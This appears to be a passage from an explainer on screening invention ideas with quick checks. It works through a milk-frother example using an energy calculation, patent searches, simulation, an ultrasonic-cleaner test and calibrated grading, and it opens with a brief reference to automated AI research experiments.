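When testing takes few enough resources, a team can test every idea instead of selecting some first. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built software that turned whole batches of ideas for training language models into code and ran them. The results still depended on which model implemented the ideas. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas to run, while GPT-5 got 42% of the same ideas to run. Similarly, if a frother fails, the cause may be a bad idea or a bad solder joint.

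### Testing part of an idea first

Nobody can test 200 frother ideas with software in this way, but an engineer can often check part of an idea's usefulness in an hour or an afternoon. It makes sense to start with the quickest check that could show that the idea won't work.

**Calculation.** Suppose a model proposes a cordless wand that heats and froths a cup of cold milk in 30 seconds, powered by two AA batteries. Users would probably love it, and a panel with 200 ideas to read might give it a 6 out of 7 for function. The energy needed to heat the milk is:

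energy = mass × specific heat × temperature rise

A 150 ml cup of milk weighs about 0.155 kg, and warming a kilogram of milk by one degree takes about 3.9 kJ. Going from 5 °C in the fridge to 60 °C in the cup is a rise of 55 degrees:

0.155 × 3.9 × 55 ≈ 33 kJ

Two new alkaline AA batteries hold about 27 kJ at best, so they could not heat one cup even if no energy were wasted. Power is a much bigger problem. Delivering 33 kJ in 30 seconds takes 1,100 watts, about as much as a small kettle uses, but two AA batteries supply only a few watts. At 3 watts, the job would take about three hours, but in practice the milk would lose heat to the room too quickly to reach 60 °C.

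Better AA batteries might close the energy gap, but not a power gap of several hundred times. The wand's function score should drop from 6 to 1. Frothing without heating is feasible because a 2-watt motor uses only 40 joules in 20 seconds, so the same batteries could in principle froth hundreds of cups. The team may want to keep the wand and drop the heater.

Rough numbers are enough to reject the wand because it fails by a wide margin, even with assumptions that favour it. If it had fallen short by a factor of two, the engineer would need better numbers before rejecting it. An idea that passes this test could still fail for other reasons.

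An earlier patent for the same idea can show that a high novelty score was wrong, and its text may describe problems the inventor ran into. The patent doesn't prove that the device works, since patent offices rarely ask for a working model. A search for "ultrasonic frother" may also miss a patent that calls the device an "acoustic foaming apparatus".

**Simulation.** Once someone has chosen the size and frequency of an ultrasonic plate for frothing milk, an engineer can simulate how far it moves at a given power. Whether the milk forms a lasting foam depends on its protein and fat, which are much harder to simulate.

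An engineer can do a crude test of whether ultrasound foams milk by standing a cup of milk in an ultrasonic cleaner, a small bath that vibrates the liquid inside it. Many laboratories have one, and the test takes minutes. Foam would be good evidence that the principle works, but a lack of foam would be weaker evidence against it, because the cleaner's frequency and power may be wrong for foaming milk.

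The Canadian results suggest that technical checks of this kind are worth the time. Analysts reserved the E grade for inventions with obvious technical flaws that they thought nobody could correct, and only one of the 70 inventions graded E in the first period reached the market. Some inventors may have given up because of the grade, but a D was also discouraging, and 4% of inventions graded D reached the market.

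### What is still a matter of judgement

Suppose the ultrasonic plate foams the milk but takes 90 seconds and makes larger bubbles than a whisk. A blind tasting can show whether people notice the bubbles, but customers may differ on whether a quiet frother is worth the extra minute.

Engineers also have to guess how much a design could improve. One may think that six months of work would cut the time to 20 seconds, while another thinks the underlying principle allows no further improvement. A prototype gives them something definite to argue about, but it can't show how well an improved version would perform. The weak link between opinions of Quirky's finished designs and their market results suggests that sales remain uncertain too.

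Teams can at least learn how accurate their own judgements are. Åstebro and Koehler recommend tying each grade to the success rate of past ideas with that grade. In their first sample, "go ahead" with a C meant a one in five chance of reaching the market, which is hard to tell from the word "recommended". A team that records a probability of success for each idea before building it can later check whether about 70% of the ideas it gave a 70% chance worked.
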